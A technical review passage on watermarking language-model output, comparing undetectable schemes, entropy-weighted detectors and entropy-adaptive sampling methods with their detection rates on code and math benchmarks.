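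### Undetectable watermarks

Even with a distortion-free watermark, a user who sends many prompts under one key may notice repeated patterns. Christ, Gunn and Zamir set a stricter standard, undetectability, which requires that no one without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original in feasible computing time, even by choosing each new prompt based on earlier answers.

Their condition for detection uses the empirical entropy of a text, −log₂ P(x), a measure of how improbable that particular text was, in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The scheme first encodes tokens as binary digits and samples normally until the text has accumulated λ bits of empirical entropy, where λ, the security parameter, is also the length of the key. By then the opening of the text is almost certainly unique, so the scheme can combine it with the key to produce fresh pseudorandom numbers for the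 rest. The detector tries every possible opening of the text it is given.

For a response of L binary digits, the proof guarantees detection once the empirical entropy reaches about 5.8λ√L bits. If each digit carries h bits of entropy, the total is hL, and the condition becomes L ≥ (5.8λ/h)². The required length again grows with the inverse square of the entropy per digit.

A simpler version by Christ and colleagues needs only 6λ bits, whatever the length. It generates complete drafts until a keyed function of the draft produces b zeros, and the detector checks for those zeros. The false-positive rate is 2^(−b), so a rate of one in a million would take about a million drafts per response. Christ and colleagues leave open whether an efficient scheme with a negligible false-positive rate can work with fewer than λ√L bits.

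They prove that some entropy requirement is unavoidable. If a scheme often marks outputs with at most t bits of empirical entropy, a user can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t. At most 2^t outputs can have entropy that low, so the user can send the same prompt repeatedly, estimate how often each one appears, and compare the frequencies with those of the original model. For a short function that the model writes in only a few ways, t is small and the test takes few queries. Golowich and Moitra (2024) note in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* that when the output is deterministic, the only indistinguishable output is the same text, which leaves no room for a watermark.

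Some later constructions need much more entropy. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) proves that an undetectable scheme exists under a cryptographic assumption. But the theorem requires more than about 0.81 bits of entropy per binary digit, out of a maximum of 1, and code has far less than that.

### Constant entropy per token, and edited text

The scheme by Christ and colleagues works when entropy is low, but only if a long stretch of text is left unedited. Later undetectable schemes survive scattered edits by using a pseudorandom code, a sequence of bits that looks random without the key and stays recognisable after many bits have changed. They generally require entropy per token that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 17 bits, far more than the entropy of most tokens.

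Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, reduce the requirement to a constant. In a long enough stretch of text, some fixed share δ of the tokens must each have at least one bit of empirical entropy, meaning that the model gave the chosen token a probability of at most one half. If two tokens are equally likely, either qualifies, but if one is nearly certain, only an unlikely alternative does. Tsur and colleagues report that in routine tasks, Llama and Mistral models give one token at least half the probability in over 90% of next-token distributions.

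The method resembles one match in SynthID-Text's tournament, with two candidate tokens and a secret function that gives each token a 0 or a 1, but here the pseudorandom code supplies a target bit for each position. If the candidates' values differ, the software keeps the one that matches the target. Otherwise, it picks either at random. Because the target bits look random, the choice does not visibly alter the model's probabilities. A forced token matches its target half the time, by chance. For a qualifying token, the two candidates have different values at least a quarter of the time, and the chosen token then always matches.

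This leaves a weak signal for the code to recover. The proof guarantees that, for at least a quarter of the possible secret functions, the share of mismatched bits is at most about 1/2 − δ/16. If a tenth of the tokens qualify, that limit is 49.4%, compared with 50% in unmarked text. The software uses a new function for each block of text, so a long enough output almost certainly includes a block whose function meets this limit.

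How much editing the watermark survives depends on the assumptions that Mazor and colleagues make:

| Edits the watermark survives | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Random substitution of just under half the tokens | Learning parity with noise is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms |
| The same, plus random deletion of any fixed share below 100% | The same, and the prompt is "natural", so that mismatches occur independently and at a constant rate |
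| A small constant share of arbitrary edits, including insertions | The "permuted codes" conjecture, and qualifying tokens make up a constant share of the whole output |

Learning parity with noise is the problem of recovering a hidden string of bits from many equations about its parity, some of which are wrong. Cryptographers use it widely, while Mazor and colleagues call the permuted-codes conjecture non-standard. Mazor and colleagues could drop the "natural" prompt condition with a pseudorandom binary code that survives both adversarial substitutions and random deletions, but no such code is known.

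The random substitutions in the first two rows can follow a plan, such as a list of synonyms, but the tokens to change must be chosen at random. Renaming a variable throughout a program changes every occurrence, not a random selection, so only the guarantee for arbitrary edits covers it. Under that guarantee, the tolerated share of edits scales roughly as δ⁴. If a tenth of the tokens qualify, δ⁴ is 0.0001, or one edit in 10,000 tokens, before constants and logarithmic factors.

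## Detectors that count informative tokens more

A provider can recover some of the diluted signal by having the detector weight each token's score. The weight is large where the model had a real choice of token and close to zero where it had none. This doesn't change how the model writes, so it works on any text that already carries a watermark. But the text and key alone aren't enough to determine how much choice the model had at each token, so the detector usually has to run a language model over the text to estimate it.

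### Weights from token entropy

Lu and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 for the green list and called it EWD. (An earlier detector, SWEET, simply skips tokens below an entropy threshold.) A model reads the text and computes the spike entropy S at each position. The token's weight is W = S − C, where C is the spike entropy of a certain token, so a certain token has zero weight. The test statistic becomes

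z′ = (total weight of green tokens − γ ΣW) / √(γ(1 − γ) ΣW²),

which equals the ordinary z when all weights are equal.

When scores are independent and equally noisy, the best weights are proportional to each token's excess score. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the bound from Kirchenbauer and colleagues implies that a token's excess score is at least 0.881 × (S − 0.568). Since C is also 0.568 at these settings, EWD's weights are proportional to that bound. For Gumbel-max, the excess score is between 0.645 and 1 times the ordinary entropy, so entropy is a nearly ideal weight.

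Suppose a user asks for code that adds up a list called `prices`, and the model's answer begins with the ten tokens below. Two of the tokens are 50/50 choices, one between `total` and `result` and the other between `item` and `price`. The other eight each have a probability of 99.9%.

| Token | Colour | Weight with the prompt | Weight without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | green | 0.157 | 0.157 |
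| `=` | red | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| `0` | green | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| new line | red | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| `for` | green | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| `item` | green | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| `in` | red | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| `prices` | red | 0.001 | 0.157 |
| `:` | green | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| new line | green | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Six of the ten tokens are green, one more than expected by chance, so the ordinary z is 0.63. With the weights in the third column, z′ depends almost entirely on the two free choices and rises to 1.41. The last column shows how the score can change when the detector doesn't have the prompt, which required the list to be called `prices`. The detector then treats that token as an even choice between `prices` and `items`. The token happens to be red, so z′ falls to 0.58, below the unweighted score.

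Weighting helps only if entropy varies within the text. If every token were a near-certain choice, all the weights would be equal and weighting would not affect detection.

Lu and colleagues tested EWD on short Python programs that StarCoder, an open code model, wrote for problems from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. Human-written reference solutions served as the unmarked texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, the plain count detected 33.1% of watermarked programs on HumanEval and 11.5% on MBPP, while EWD detected 46.6% and 56.7%. SWEET's detector reached 45.5% and 40.9%, so nearly all of EWD's gain on HumanEval came from ignoring forced tokens rather than from its finer weights. On news text, the plain count already caught 98.5%, which left almost no room for improvement.

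Those results relied on the original prompts. When the researchers replaced every MBPP prompt with one generic function header, EWD's F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, fell from 0.830 to 0.600 at a 5% false-positive rate. This corresponds to power falling from 74% to about 45%, while the plain count, which needs no prompt, stayed at 35%. Losing the prompt removed about three quarters of EWD's advantage over the plain count. EWD needed only modest extra computing, taking 0.083 seconds per 200-token text instead of 0.039.

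### Scoring the token that was chosen

EWD weights a token by the entropy of the model's probabilities before the choice, so the weight is the same whichever token the model picks. Suppose a red token has 99% probability, a green token has 1%, and the text contains the green one. With δ = 2, the watermark raises the green token's probability from 1% to 6.9%, so its appearance is good evidence of a watermark. Yet EWD gives it about 1/23 of the weight it gives a token chosen from two equally likely options.

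Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector*, correct this by comparing two probabilities for each token, one with the watermark and one without. Their detector, BRWD, adds up the logarithm of the ratio. If G and R are the model's total probabilities for green and red tokens at a given position, the score is

δ − ln(e^δ G + R) for a green token, and −ln(e^δ G + R) for a red one.

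In the example, the less likely green token scores +1.94, while the more likely red token would have scored −0.06. When a green and a red token are equally likely, the green one scores +0.57 and the red one −1.43.

The total is a log-likelihood ratio. Huang, Su and colleagues prove that no other test has more power at the same false-positive rate, assuming that unmarked text follows the model's own distribution. Under that assumption, the total rises by about 0.021 per token on average in a watermarked text made up entirely of near-certain choices. It reaches 10.4 after roughly 500 tokens, and a threshold of 10.4 keeps the false-positive rate at or below that of a z = 4 test, which is 3 in 100,000. A test that counts green tokens needs 13,800 tokens to reach z = 4 on the same text.

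The gain comes from unlikely tokens, so it is lost if a developer's tests reject every program that contains one. The likely tokens that remain score about −0.013 each on average, so BRWD would count a long, correct program as weak evidence against the watermark.

People don't write code by sampling from a language model, and a detector that assumes they do can lose most of the gap between the mean scores of marked and unmarked programs, even if it is optimal in theory. Huang, Su and colleagues estimated this loss with simulated unmarked programs, some of which were about as hard for the model to predict as human solutions are. The gap was 89.2 when the detector used the true distribution, but 16.5 when it used the model's distribution instead.

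It still did better than EWD in the experiments. These used StarCoder2-7B for code and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, both at a temperature of 0.2. The table shows power at a 1% false-positive rate for the green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

| Task | Plain green count | EWD, with prompt | BRWD, with prompt | EWD, generic prompt | BRWD, generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
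| HumanEval | 10.9% | 44.5% | 63.9% | 24.6% | 29.8% |
| MBPP | 8.0% | 35.1% | 43.6% | 17.1% | 28.9% |
| GSM8K | 8.0% | 52.6% | 91.0% | 11.6% | 27.3% |

The loss is greatest in mathematics, where BRWD falls from 91% to 27% without the question. This is expected because the numbers in a solution come from the problem and are hard to predict without it. A teacher checking homework can supply the question, but the prompt is usually unavailable for a program found in a public repository.

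The HumanEval figures are also rough because the collection has only 164 problems. A 1% false-positive rate therefore allows at most one wrongly flagged human solution, and the threshold depends on the one or two that happen to score highest.

Detection is also harder with some models than with others. With Llama-2-7B, an older general-purpose model, the plain count detected 73% of the GSM8K solutions, while EWD and BRWD each detected 90–91%. The texts on which the plain count failed came from the two specialised models.

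Editing the code reduces BRWD's advantage. After the researchers renamed half of the variables in the MBPP programs, BRWD caught 14.8% and EWD caught 15.9% at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 5% rate, BRWD still led, 47.0% to 29.9%.

### TextSeal's weighted test

Meta's TextSeal uses entropy weights in a test that gives a p-value. Sander and colleagues run a model over the text, estimate the entropy H_i at each position and set the weight to

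w_i = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H_i − H_min)/(H_max − H_min),

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in that text. The weights run from 0.1 to 1, so every token still counts for something.

The floor of 0.1 only slightly increases the number of tokens the detector needs. In the earlier example of one even choice in every ten tokens, ideal weights would reduce the 6,400 tokens that single-key Gumbel-max needs to 640, and TextSeal's weights would reduce them to about 700. The scaling is riskier, because a single very uncertain token lowers the weight of all the others. If a comment in the program contains a token with an entropy of 5 nats, an even choice gets a weight of only 0.22. The detector then needs about 1,800 tokens, not counting any evidence from the comment itself. A square-root weight narrows such gaps between token weights, and it worked best when Sander and colleagues later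 tested student models.

With unequal weights, the total for unmarked text no longer follows the exact gamma distribution that the plain test uses. Sander and colleagues approximate it with another gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. With one key, the mean is Σw and the variance Σw², which gives

shape = (Σw)²/Σw², scale = Σw²/Σw.

The shape acts as an effective number of tokens. One token of weight 1 and nine of weight 0.1 have a shape of 3.3, compared with 10 for ten equally weighted tokens. TextSeal's use of two keys multiplies the variance by α² + (1 − α)², where α is the share of tokens that use the second key. A normal distribution would be simpler but would understate how often unmarked text reaches a high score.

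The size of the model that estimates entropy makes a large difference. Sander and colleagues measured this on answers by the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5-27B. They set the token weights using either that model or a related 0.8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

| Source of the weights | Median −log₁₀ p | Time per token | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 0.007 ms | 0 GB |
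| 4-bit 0.8B model | 6.2 | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| 27B generator | 8.2 | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

Weighting tokens by entropy lowers the median p-value from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ when the small model estimates the entropy, and to 6 × 10⁻⁹ when the large generator does. Since −log₁₀ p grows roughly in proportion to length, the small model's estimates help about as much as 30% more text would, and the generator's about as much as 70% more. The test used prose answers to everyday questions. Weighting could help more in code, where the contrast between free and forced tokens is sharper, but the entropy estimates could also be worse there if the prompt is missing.

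TextSeal loses some signal for a reason unrelated to entropy. The detector cannot determine which of the two keys produced a token, so it averages the scores from both. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the software uses the keys equally often, averaging halves the excess but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the detector needs twice as many tokens. TextSeal2 avoids the loss by merging the two keys' random numbers before it picks a token. With 100-token answers and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, its detection rate was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's at equal output diversity.

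### False positives when the weights are wrong

A wrong entropy estimate makes TextSeal's test weaker, but it should not lead to more false accusations. The detector computes the weights from the text without using the key, so the scores for unmarked text are random whatever the weights are. This protection against false accusations relies on the gamma approximation being accurate and on the detector counting each repeated combination of window and token only once.

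Sander and colleagues checked the false-positive rate on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, with weights from the 0.8B model. The measured rate never exceeded the nominal one. They did not repeat the check on code, where windows recur more often.

BRWD has no comparable safeguard, because Huang, Su and colleagues set its threshold from a sample of human texts. When a person writes a token to which the model gave a very low probability, the score can rise or fall by nearly 2, depending on the colours. A programmer with an unusual style therefore gets more variable scores than one who writes typical solutions, and a threshold that suits typical solutions could wrongly flag the unusual programmer more often.

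For Gumbel-max, a likelihood ratio can avoid this problem. If the detector estimates that the chosen token had probability p, the ratio is (1/p) × R^(1/p − 1). In unmarked text R is uniform, so the ratio averages 1 for every p. By Markov's inequality, the product of the ratios over an unmarked text exceeds 1/α with probability at most α, even if every estimate of p is wrong. With correct estimates, the detector would need about 290 tokens of near-certain choices to reach the false-positive rate of z = 4, compared with 6,900 for the unweighted sum.

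SynthID-Text has a detector, trained on labelled examples, that returns the probability that a text is watermarked. Sander and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because it does not guarantee a false-positive rate and became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also could not reproduce its published performance. The guarantee is missing because the probability depends on the training examples. Anthropic, whose watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, said in August that its check gives the likelihood that Claude was involved, but did not explain how it would limit false positives.

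### Better tests without a model

Some researchers have tried to improve detection without running a language model. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) presents a test for Gumbel-max watermarks that averages the likelihood ratio over many possible next-token distributions. If these assumed distributions are wrong, the test loses power but keeps its false-positive guarantee. On text from two open models, the test separated marked from unmarked text better than a simpler version that assumed one shape of distribution. The best existing score usually did even better, so the test's main benefit is steadier performance when the model's distributions are unknown.

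*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) replaces Aaronson's sum with a test of whether the recomputed random numbers are uniform. It proves that this test is close to the best possible among methods that don't use the model, if next-token distributions are drawn independently from a common source.

That limit is still far short of what a detector that has access to the model can do. In the near-certain choice, a detector that knew the odds were always 99 to 1, but not which candidate was the likely one, would need about 4,700 tokens, compared with the 290 above for a detector that knew both.

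For some watermarks, a better test can't help much. OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of each token's entropy the key can use, so that repeated answers to a prompt still vary. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) analyses how the text length needed for detection grows as the top token's probability approaches 1. If the probability left for other tokens falls tenfold, the best test for Gumbel-max needs roughly ten times as many tokens. For basic textGrain, whose table of random values has a fixed number of columns, every test needs roughly a hundred times as many. The plain sum already achieves that growth rate, although its miss rate falls more slowly than the best test's as texts get longer.

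### Adding an ordinary AI-text detector

When a watermark leaves too little evidence, a detector can also use the style of the text. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) combined watermark scores with five ordinary AI-text detectors. They generated marked answers with two small open models, Gemma-7B-instruct and Mistral-7B-instruct, and compared the first 100 tokens with human answers or the other model's answers to the same prompts.

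One hybrid is a cascade, which flags a text if the watermark score is high and otherwise uses the ordinary detector. Another uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns how much weight to give each score. The most useful detector to combine with the watermark was RoBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise answers from the model being tested. In distinguishing Gemma's answers from human ones, Gumbel-max alone was 90.4% accurate, RoBERTa alone was 86.0% accurate, and logistic regression on both scores was 98.3% accurate.

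Bahri and Wieting also sorted the prompts into fifths by the entropy of the answers. In the lowest fifth, adding RoBERTa through logistic regression could raise accuracy from 75% to over 95%. RoBERTa's accuracy hardly depended on entropy, and the hybrids that used it kept accuracy in the high 90s in all five groups. The answers were prose sampled at a temperature of 1, so even the lowest fifth may have had more entropy than typical code.

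These accuracies come from equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, so guessing gives 50%. A detector with 95% accuracy could wrongly flag one unmarked text in twenty. Bahri and Wieting also found similar gains at false-positive rates of up to 1%, but a z = 4 test has a far lower rate of 3 in 100,000.

A hybrid can identify the source model only if its ordinary detector can distinguish that model from others. Two of the five ordinary detectors, Binoculars and RADAR, look for signs of AI text in general. They help separate Gemma's answers from human ones, but another model's answers may look just as artificial. RoBERTa was trained with Mistral's answers as negative examples, and the hybrid remained useful when the unmarked texts came from Mistral. The experiment doesn't show how it would perform on text from a third model or a fine-tuned copy of Gemma, either of which could write in a style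 similar to Gemma's.

A match with a secret key is better evidence of a text's source than token probabilities are, because it doesn't depend on style. In a cascade, only the texts that pass the watermark test have that evidence. When Bahri and Wieting paired Gumbel-max with a detector based on Gemma's own token probabilities, the watermark test settled 21.6% of all texts. Half of the texts were marked, so the test settled at most 43% of the marked ones. The cascade caught any others by their token probabilities alone. For users to tell the two kinds of evidence apart, a detection service would have to report the watermark's p-value separately from the combined score.

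This separation matters more when text is paraphrased. After Gemini 1.5 Pro reworded the marked answers, watermark detection was close to chance, while the ordinary detectors still classified around 70–80% of texts correctly. A hybrid can still flag such a text as AI-written, but the key no longer provides evidence of which model wrote the original.

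## Sampling rules that adapt to entropy

A detector can recover only the signal that sampling put into the text, so some researchers have changed the sampling step. The simplest change is to stop marking tokens where the model has no real choice. This adds no signal, but it keeps forced tokens from diluting the test and prevents some errors. Other methods get more evidence from each free choice, either by dividing the vocabulary more carefully or by making better use of the key's randomness.

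### Leaving near-certain tokens unmarked

After `import numpy as`, a code model almost always writes `np`. Biasing that choice adds almost no evidence of a watermark, and when the bias does change the token, the program probably breaks. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SWEET, which does not bias such tokens. Before each token, the software computes the entropy of the next-token distribution. If the entropy is above a threshold τ, it adds δ to the green tokens as usual. Otherwise it samples from the model's unmodified distribution.

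The detector recomputes the entropies and applies the ordinary z-test to the tokens above the threshold. It therefore needs the model, or a good substitute, and preferably the prompt.

SWEET loses the small excess score that near-certain tokens would have added, but it introduces fewer errors into the code. A provider can therefore use a larger δ on the remaining tokens for the same code quality.

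A threshold can also discard too many tokens. Because z grows only with the square root of the number of tokens counted, if the remaining tokens have twice the average excess score of the whole text, they must make up more than a quarter of the text for the test to improve. Lee and colleagues prove a condition of this form for the lower bound on z. In their experiments, detection first improved as they raised the threshold, then declined.

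SWEET was tested with StarCoder on HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. Their human solutions average only 57 tokens. The table compares each method's best detection rate when watermarking lost roughly a tenth of the problems that the unmarked model solved. "Detected" is the share of watermarked samples identified at a false-positive rate below 5%.

| Benchmark | Solved, unmarked | Solved, green list | Detected, green list | Solved, SWEET | Detected, SWEET |
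|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

SWEET's advantage did not extend to a Java version of HumanEval, where it detected 45.7% of programs compared with 51.8% for the green list, although SWEET's programs were correct slightly more often.

Lee and colleagues also measured AUROC, the probability that a random watermarked program scores higher than a random human-written one, where 0.5 is chance. A strong enough green list can reach 0.9 on DS-1000, but the model then solves only 8.6% of the problems, compared with 18.8% with SWEET.

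Raising the temperature to create more entropy was a worse trade-off. On HumanEval, a distortion-free scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues had a detection score of 0.49 at the low temperature used for code. At a temperature of 1, the score rose to 0.73, but the model solved only 19.3% of the problems, and only 18.3% even without a watermark.

SWEET's detector lost accuracy when it used generic prompts instead of the originals, but it still beat the green-list method. It lost little accuracy when LLaMA2-7B estimated the entropies for text from LLaMA2-13B, a larger model trained on the same data.

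Renaming variables weakened detection more. When Lee and colleagues replaced every variable name in 273 watermarked MBPP programs with a random string, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8. Variable names account for many of a program's high-entropy tokens, so a user can easily change much of the evidence for the watermark.

### Estimating entropy with a small network

A provider may not want to give outside detectors a copy of its model, and running a large model over every suspect text takes a lot of computation. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters, with a 130-million-parameter network at detection. An embedding model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, and a small classifier predicts from them whether the next token's entropy is below a threshold.

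Using the classifier during both generation and detection worked better than using it only for detection. If the classifier misjudges a token during generation, it makes the same mistake during detection, so the detector still counts the tokens that the software marked.

On HumanEval, the small network nearly matched the full model. At a false-positive rate below 5%, Invisible Entropy detected 78.7% of watermarked programs and SWEET detected 78.9%. StarCoder solved 29.4% of the problems with Invisible Entropy and 30.1% with SWEET. When a 1-billion-parameter relative of StarCoder estimated the entropies for SWEET's detector, detection fell to 61.5%. SWEET's 78.9% is lower than the 83.5% above because it averages over several thresholds.

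On MBPP, Invisible Entropy detected 53.4%, while EWD, the entropy-weighted detector, detected 56.7% with the 1-billion-parameter model. Invisible Entropy's classifier was trained on MBPP, which should have given it an advantage. Neither benchmark shows how well the classifier would handle long programs or other programming languages.

The method also searches for a separate threshold for each text, based on how the share of marked tokens and the number of green tokens change from one threshold to the next. The paper argues that this search leaves the false-positive rate unchanged because z has the same distribution at every fixed threshold. But the number of green tokens depends on the key, so the search can select a threshold at which an unmarked text happens to score high. To be safe, a provider would have to run the same search on human texts and use the results to set the cutoff for z.

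### Setting the threshold by context

A single entropy threshold may not suit an answer that contains code, comments and an explanation. *CATMARK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the threshold during generation. It groups similar next-token distributions and records the entropies in each group. If a group's mean entropy is μ, the threshold is the e^(−μ) quantile of those entropies. In a group with a mean of 0.1, it marks only about the top 10% of tokens by entropy, and in a group with a mean of 1, about 63%.

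The detector can't reconstruct the groups, so it uses the same formula to compute one threshold for the whole text and weights the tokens above that threshold by entropy. Like SWEET's detector, it needs the model's entropies.

Zhang and colleagues used two 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one specialised in code, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems that require worked solutions. The table shows the share of problems solved, then power at a false-positive rate below 5%.

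| Benchmark | Green list, plain count | SWEET, τ = 0.6 | SWEET, τ = 1.2 | EWD | CATMARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 74.4% / 21.3% | 81.1% / 67.7% | 82.3% / 43.9% | 74.6% / 81.7% | 82.3% / 82.9% |
| MBPP | 50.5% / 10.4% | 50.9% / 65.8% | 51.5% / 33.4% | 50.5% / 64.4% | 51.6% / 67.2% |
| MATH-500 | 68.6% / 55.0% | 70.0% / 96.6% | 69.4% / 79.8% | 68.6% / 99.0% | 71.6% / 99.0% |

CATMARK detected little more than EWD did, so its main benefit was in accuracy, especially on HumanEval. It too adds no signal to a free choice. Its theorem on detectability doesn't explain the small gain in detection. The theorem covers tokens with a spike entropy below γ + (1 − γ)e^(−δ). With the constant that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, that is the spike entropy of a completely certain token, which is the lowest possible, so the theorem covers no tokens.

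In the two code tasks, the models had to comment every line. Comments can be worded in many ways, so these detection rates are not comparable with those for programs without comments. Even without comments, results vary widely between models, so methods can be compared reliably only within the same experiment.

### Putting the likeliest tokens on opposite sides

When the model has two plausible next tokens, a random split into green and red lists puts both on the same list half the time, and the choice between them then gives no signal. With m plausible tokens, the chance that all of them share a list is 2^(1−m), or one in four for three tokens.

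*SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) avoids this by pairing tokens of similar probability. It ranks the tokens by probability, pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then uses the key to make one token in each pair green and the other red. The two most likely tokens therefore always have different colours. Pairing only these two and splitting the rest of the vocabulary at random gives most of the benefit.

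For an even choice with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, this raises the green rate from 0.690 to 0.881 and reduces the number of tokens needed to reach z = 4 from 110 to about 28. Each token still has a 50% chance of being chosen on average. A random split needs at least 64 tokens, however large δ is.

The benefit is less clear for the near-certain choice. The number of tokens needed falls from about 13,800 to 3,450, but the unlikely token, which appears 1% of the time without a watermark, now appears 3.5% of the time instead of 2.3%. A random split with δ raised to about 2.6 would distort the choice equally and need about 4,400 tokens, so most of the apparent gain comes from changing the text more.

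Gu, Du and Grundy prove that if the top token has probability p, the green list holds at least (1 − p)/2 of the total probability. In the worst case, the less likely token of every pair is green. The second most likely token is at least as likely as the third, the fourth at least as likely as the fifth, and so on, so these green tokens together hold at least half of the remaining 1 − p. This lower bound approaches zero as p approaches 1.

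The detector needs the model's ranking to determine the colours, so a missing prompt can change them. With a random green list, a missing prompt affects only the weights. The table shows EWD's power at a 1% false-positive rate with a random split and with SSG.

| Model and task | Random, with prompt | SSG, with prompt | Random, generic prompt | SSG, generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 50.6% | 43.3% | 28.0% |
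| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP | 57.4% | 74.3% | 67.5% | 68.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, HumanEval | 26.8% | 59.1% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, MBPP | 87.7% | 97.1% | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GSM8K | 93.2% | 96.2% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | 74.2% | 99.2% | 70.5% | 68.2% |

SSG improved detection in every row with the prompt, but with a generic prompt it helped slightly in three rows and hurt in the other three. The individual figures are rough. EWD's power with a random split rose in both Qwen rows when the prompt was removed, although removing it should not help.

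Gu, Du and Grundy report that SSG did not reduce accuracy further, but their data can't rule out a loss of a few percentage points. The plain count and EWD both score text from the same generator, so the share of problems solved should be the same for both. But for LLaMA-3-8B on HumanEval, the reported shares were 27.4% and 34.1%.

### Why WaterMod's perfect score is misleading

*WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two most likely tokens, but by rank alone. Counting from zero, it makes either all even ranks or all odd ranks green. It uses the key to choose between them, picking odd ranks with probability (H/H_max)^1.2, where H is the entropy and H_max is its maximum. This protects text quality because the top token, at rank 0, is nearly always green when entropy is low.

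It also removes most of the key's influence. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the odd ranks are green about 3% of the time in an evenly split choice and 0.2% of the time in the near-certain one. But the detector's score is calculated as if unmarked text were green half the time, so an unmarked 100-token answer in which the model always takes its top choice would be at least about 97% green and score above 9.

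Park and colleagues tested WaterMod with Qwen2.5-1.5B, always taking the highest-scoring token. On GSM8K, WaterMod reached an AUROC of 100% and the model solved 53.8% of the problems. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more test cases, the figures were 82.7% and 36.8%. Humans wrote all the unmarked texts, so these tests can't show whether the detector is recognising the watermark or just text made of tokens the model ranks highest. The marked GSM8K answers scored 14.89 on average, about the maximum for 222 tokens, which requires every token to be green. This is consistent with the detector mostly recognising the model's top-ranked tokens.

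A second version of WaterMod encodes a 16-bit message by splitting the ranks into four classes and favouring one according to the message. This can influence the text far more, and it appears to do so, since the model solved only 40.3% of GSM8K problems and 26.2% of MBPP+ problems. The detection AUROC, again measured against human text, was 96.9% on GSM8K and 98.3% on MBPP+.

### Drawing a second time

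*Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents STA-1, a distortion-free watermark. The software draws a token from the model's distribution and keeps it if it is green. If the token is red, it draws once more and keeps the second token whatever its colour. The detector counts green tokens and needs only the text and the key.

With γ = 0.5, STA-1 gives each token the same probability as one round of SynthID-Text's tournament. The excess score is therefore the same, and STA-1 provides no more signal than earlier distortion-free schemes.

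STA-1 has the advantage that no single key can distort a choice very much. If Gumbel-max picks the unlikely token in a near-certain choice, asking again produces the same mistake. With STA-1, the chance of picking that token never exceeds about 2%, so a second attempt will probably avoid it.

Mao and colleagues tested this on HumanEval with a variant of LLaMA-2-7B, generating ten programs per problem under ten different keys. Among problems solved at least once, STA-1 averaged more than 3.1 correct programs out of ten, while the other distortion-free schemes averaged fewer than 2.9. Detection was weak for all the schemes. At a threshold of z = 2, STA-1's AUC was 0.677 and the others' ranged from 0.628 to 0.671, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers computed AUC after applying a threshold, so these values are not comparable with the AUROC figures above.

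An extended version, STA-M, adds signal but is no longer distortion-free. When entropy is above a threshold, it redraws a red token up to M times until it gets a green one. With M = 16, AUC rose to 0.764, close to the green list's 0.775 at δ = 2. The model solved 47.6% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 37.2% under the green list and 53.7% without a watermark. The entropy threshold for code was 1.95, higher than the entropy of a choice among three equally likely tokens, so the extra signal comes only from positions where the next token is unusually uncertain.

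### Optimising the use of the key

Tsur and colleagues treat the design of a distortion-free watermark as an optimisation problem. At each position, the key supplies a number s between 1 and k, and a fixed table f gives a score for every combination of token and s. The sampling rule makes high-scoring combinations as common as possible while keeping each token's average probability unchanged. This is an optimal transport problem, which the software solves approximately at every step. The designer then chooses the table that gives the best result in the worst case:

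max over f, min over P, max over sampling rules of (average marked score − average unmarked score),

where P can be any next-token distribution whose top probability is at most λ.

SimplexWater solves this problem with scores of 0 and 1. In the near-certain choice, about a quarter of the key values give the likely token a 0 and the other token a 1. The rule picks the other token only at those key values, with a 4% chance, so its average probability stays at 1%. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.51, compared with 0.505 for one round of SynthID-Text. SimplexWater therefore needs about 40,000 tokens instead of 163,000 for near-certain choices, and 64 instead of 256 for even choices.

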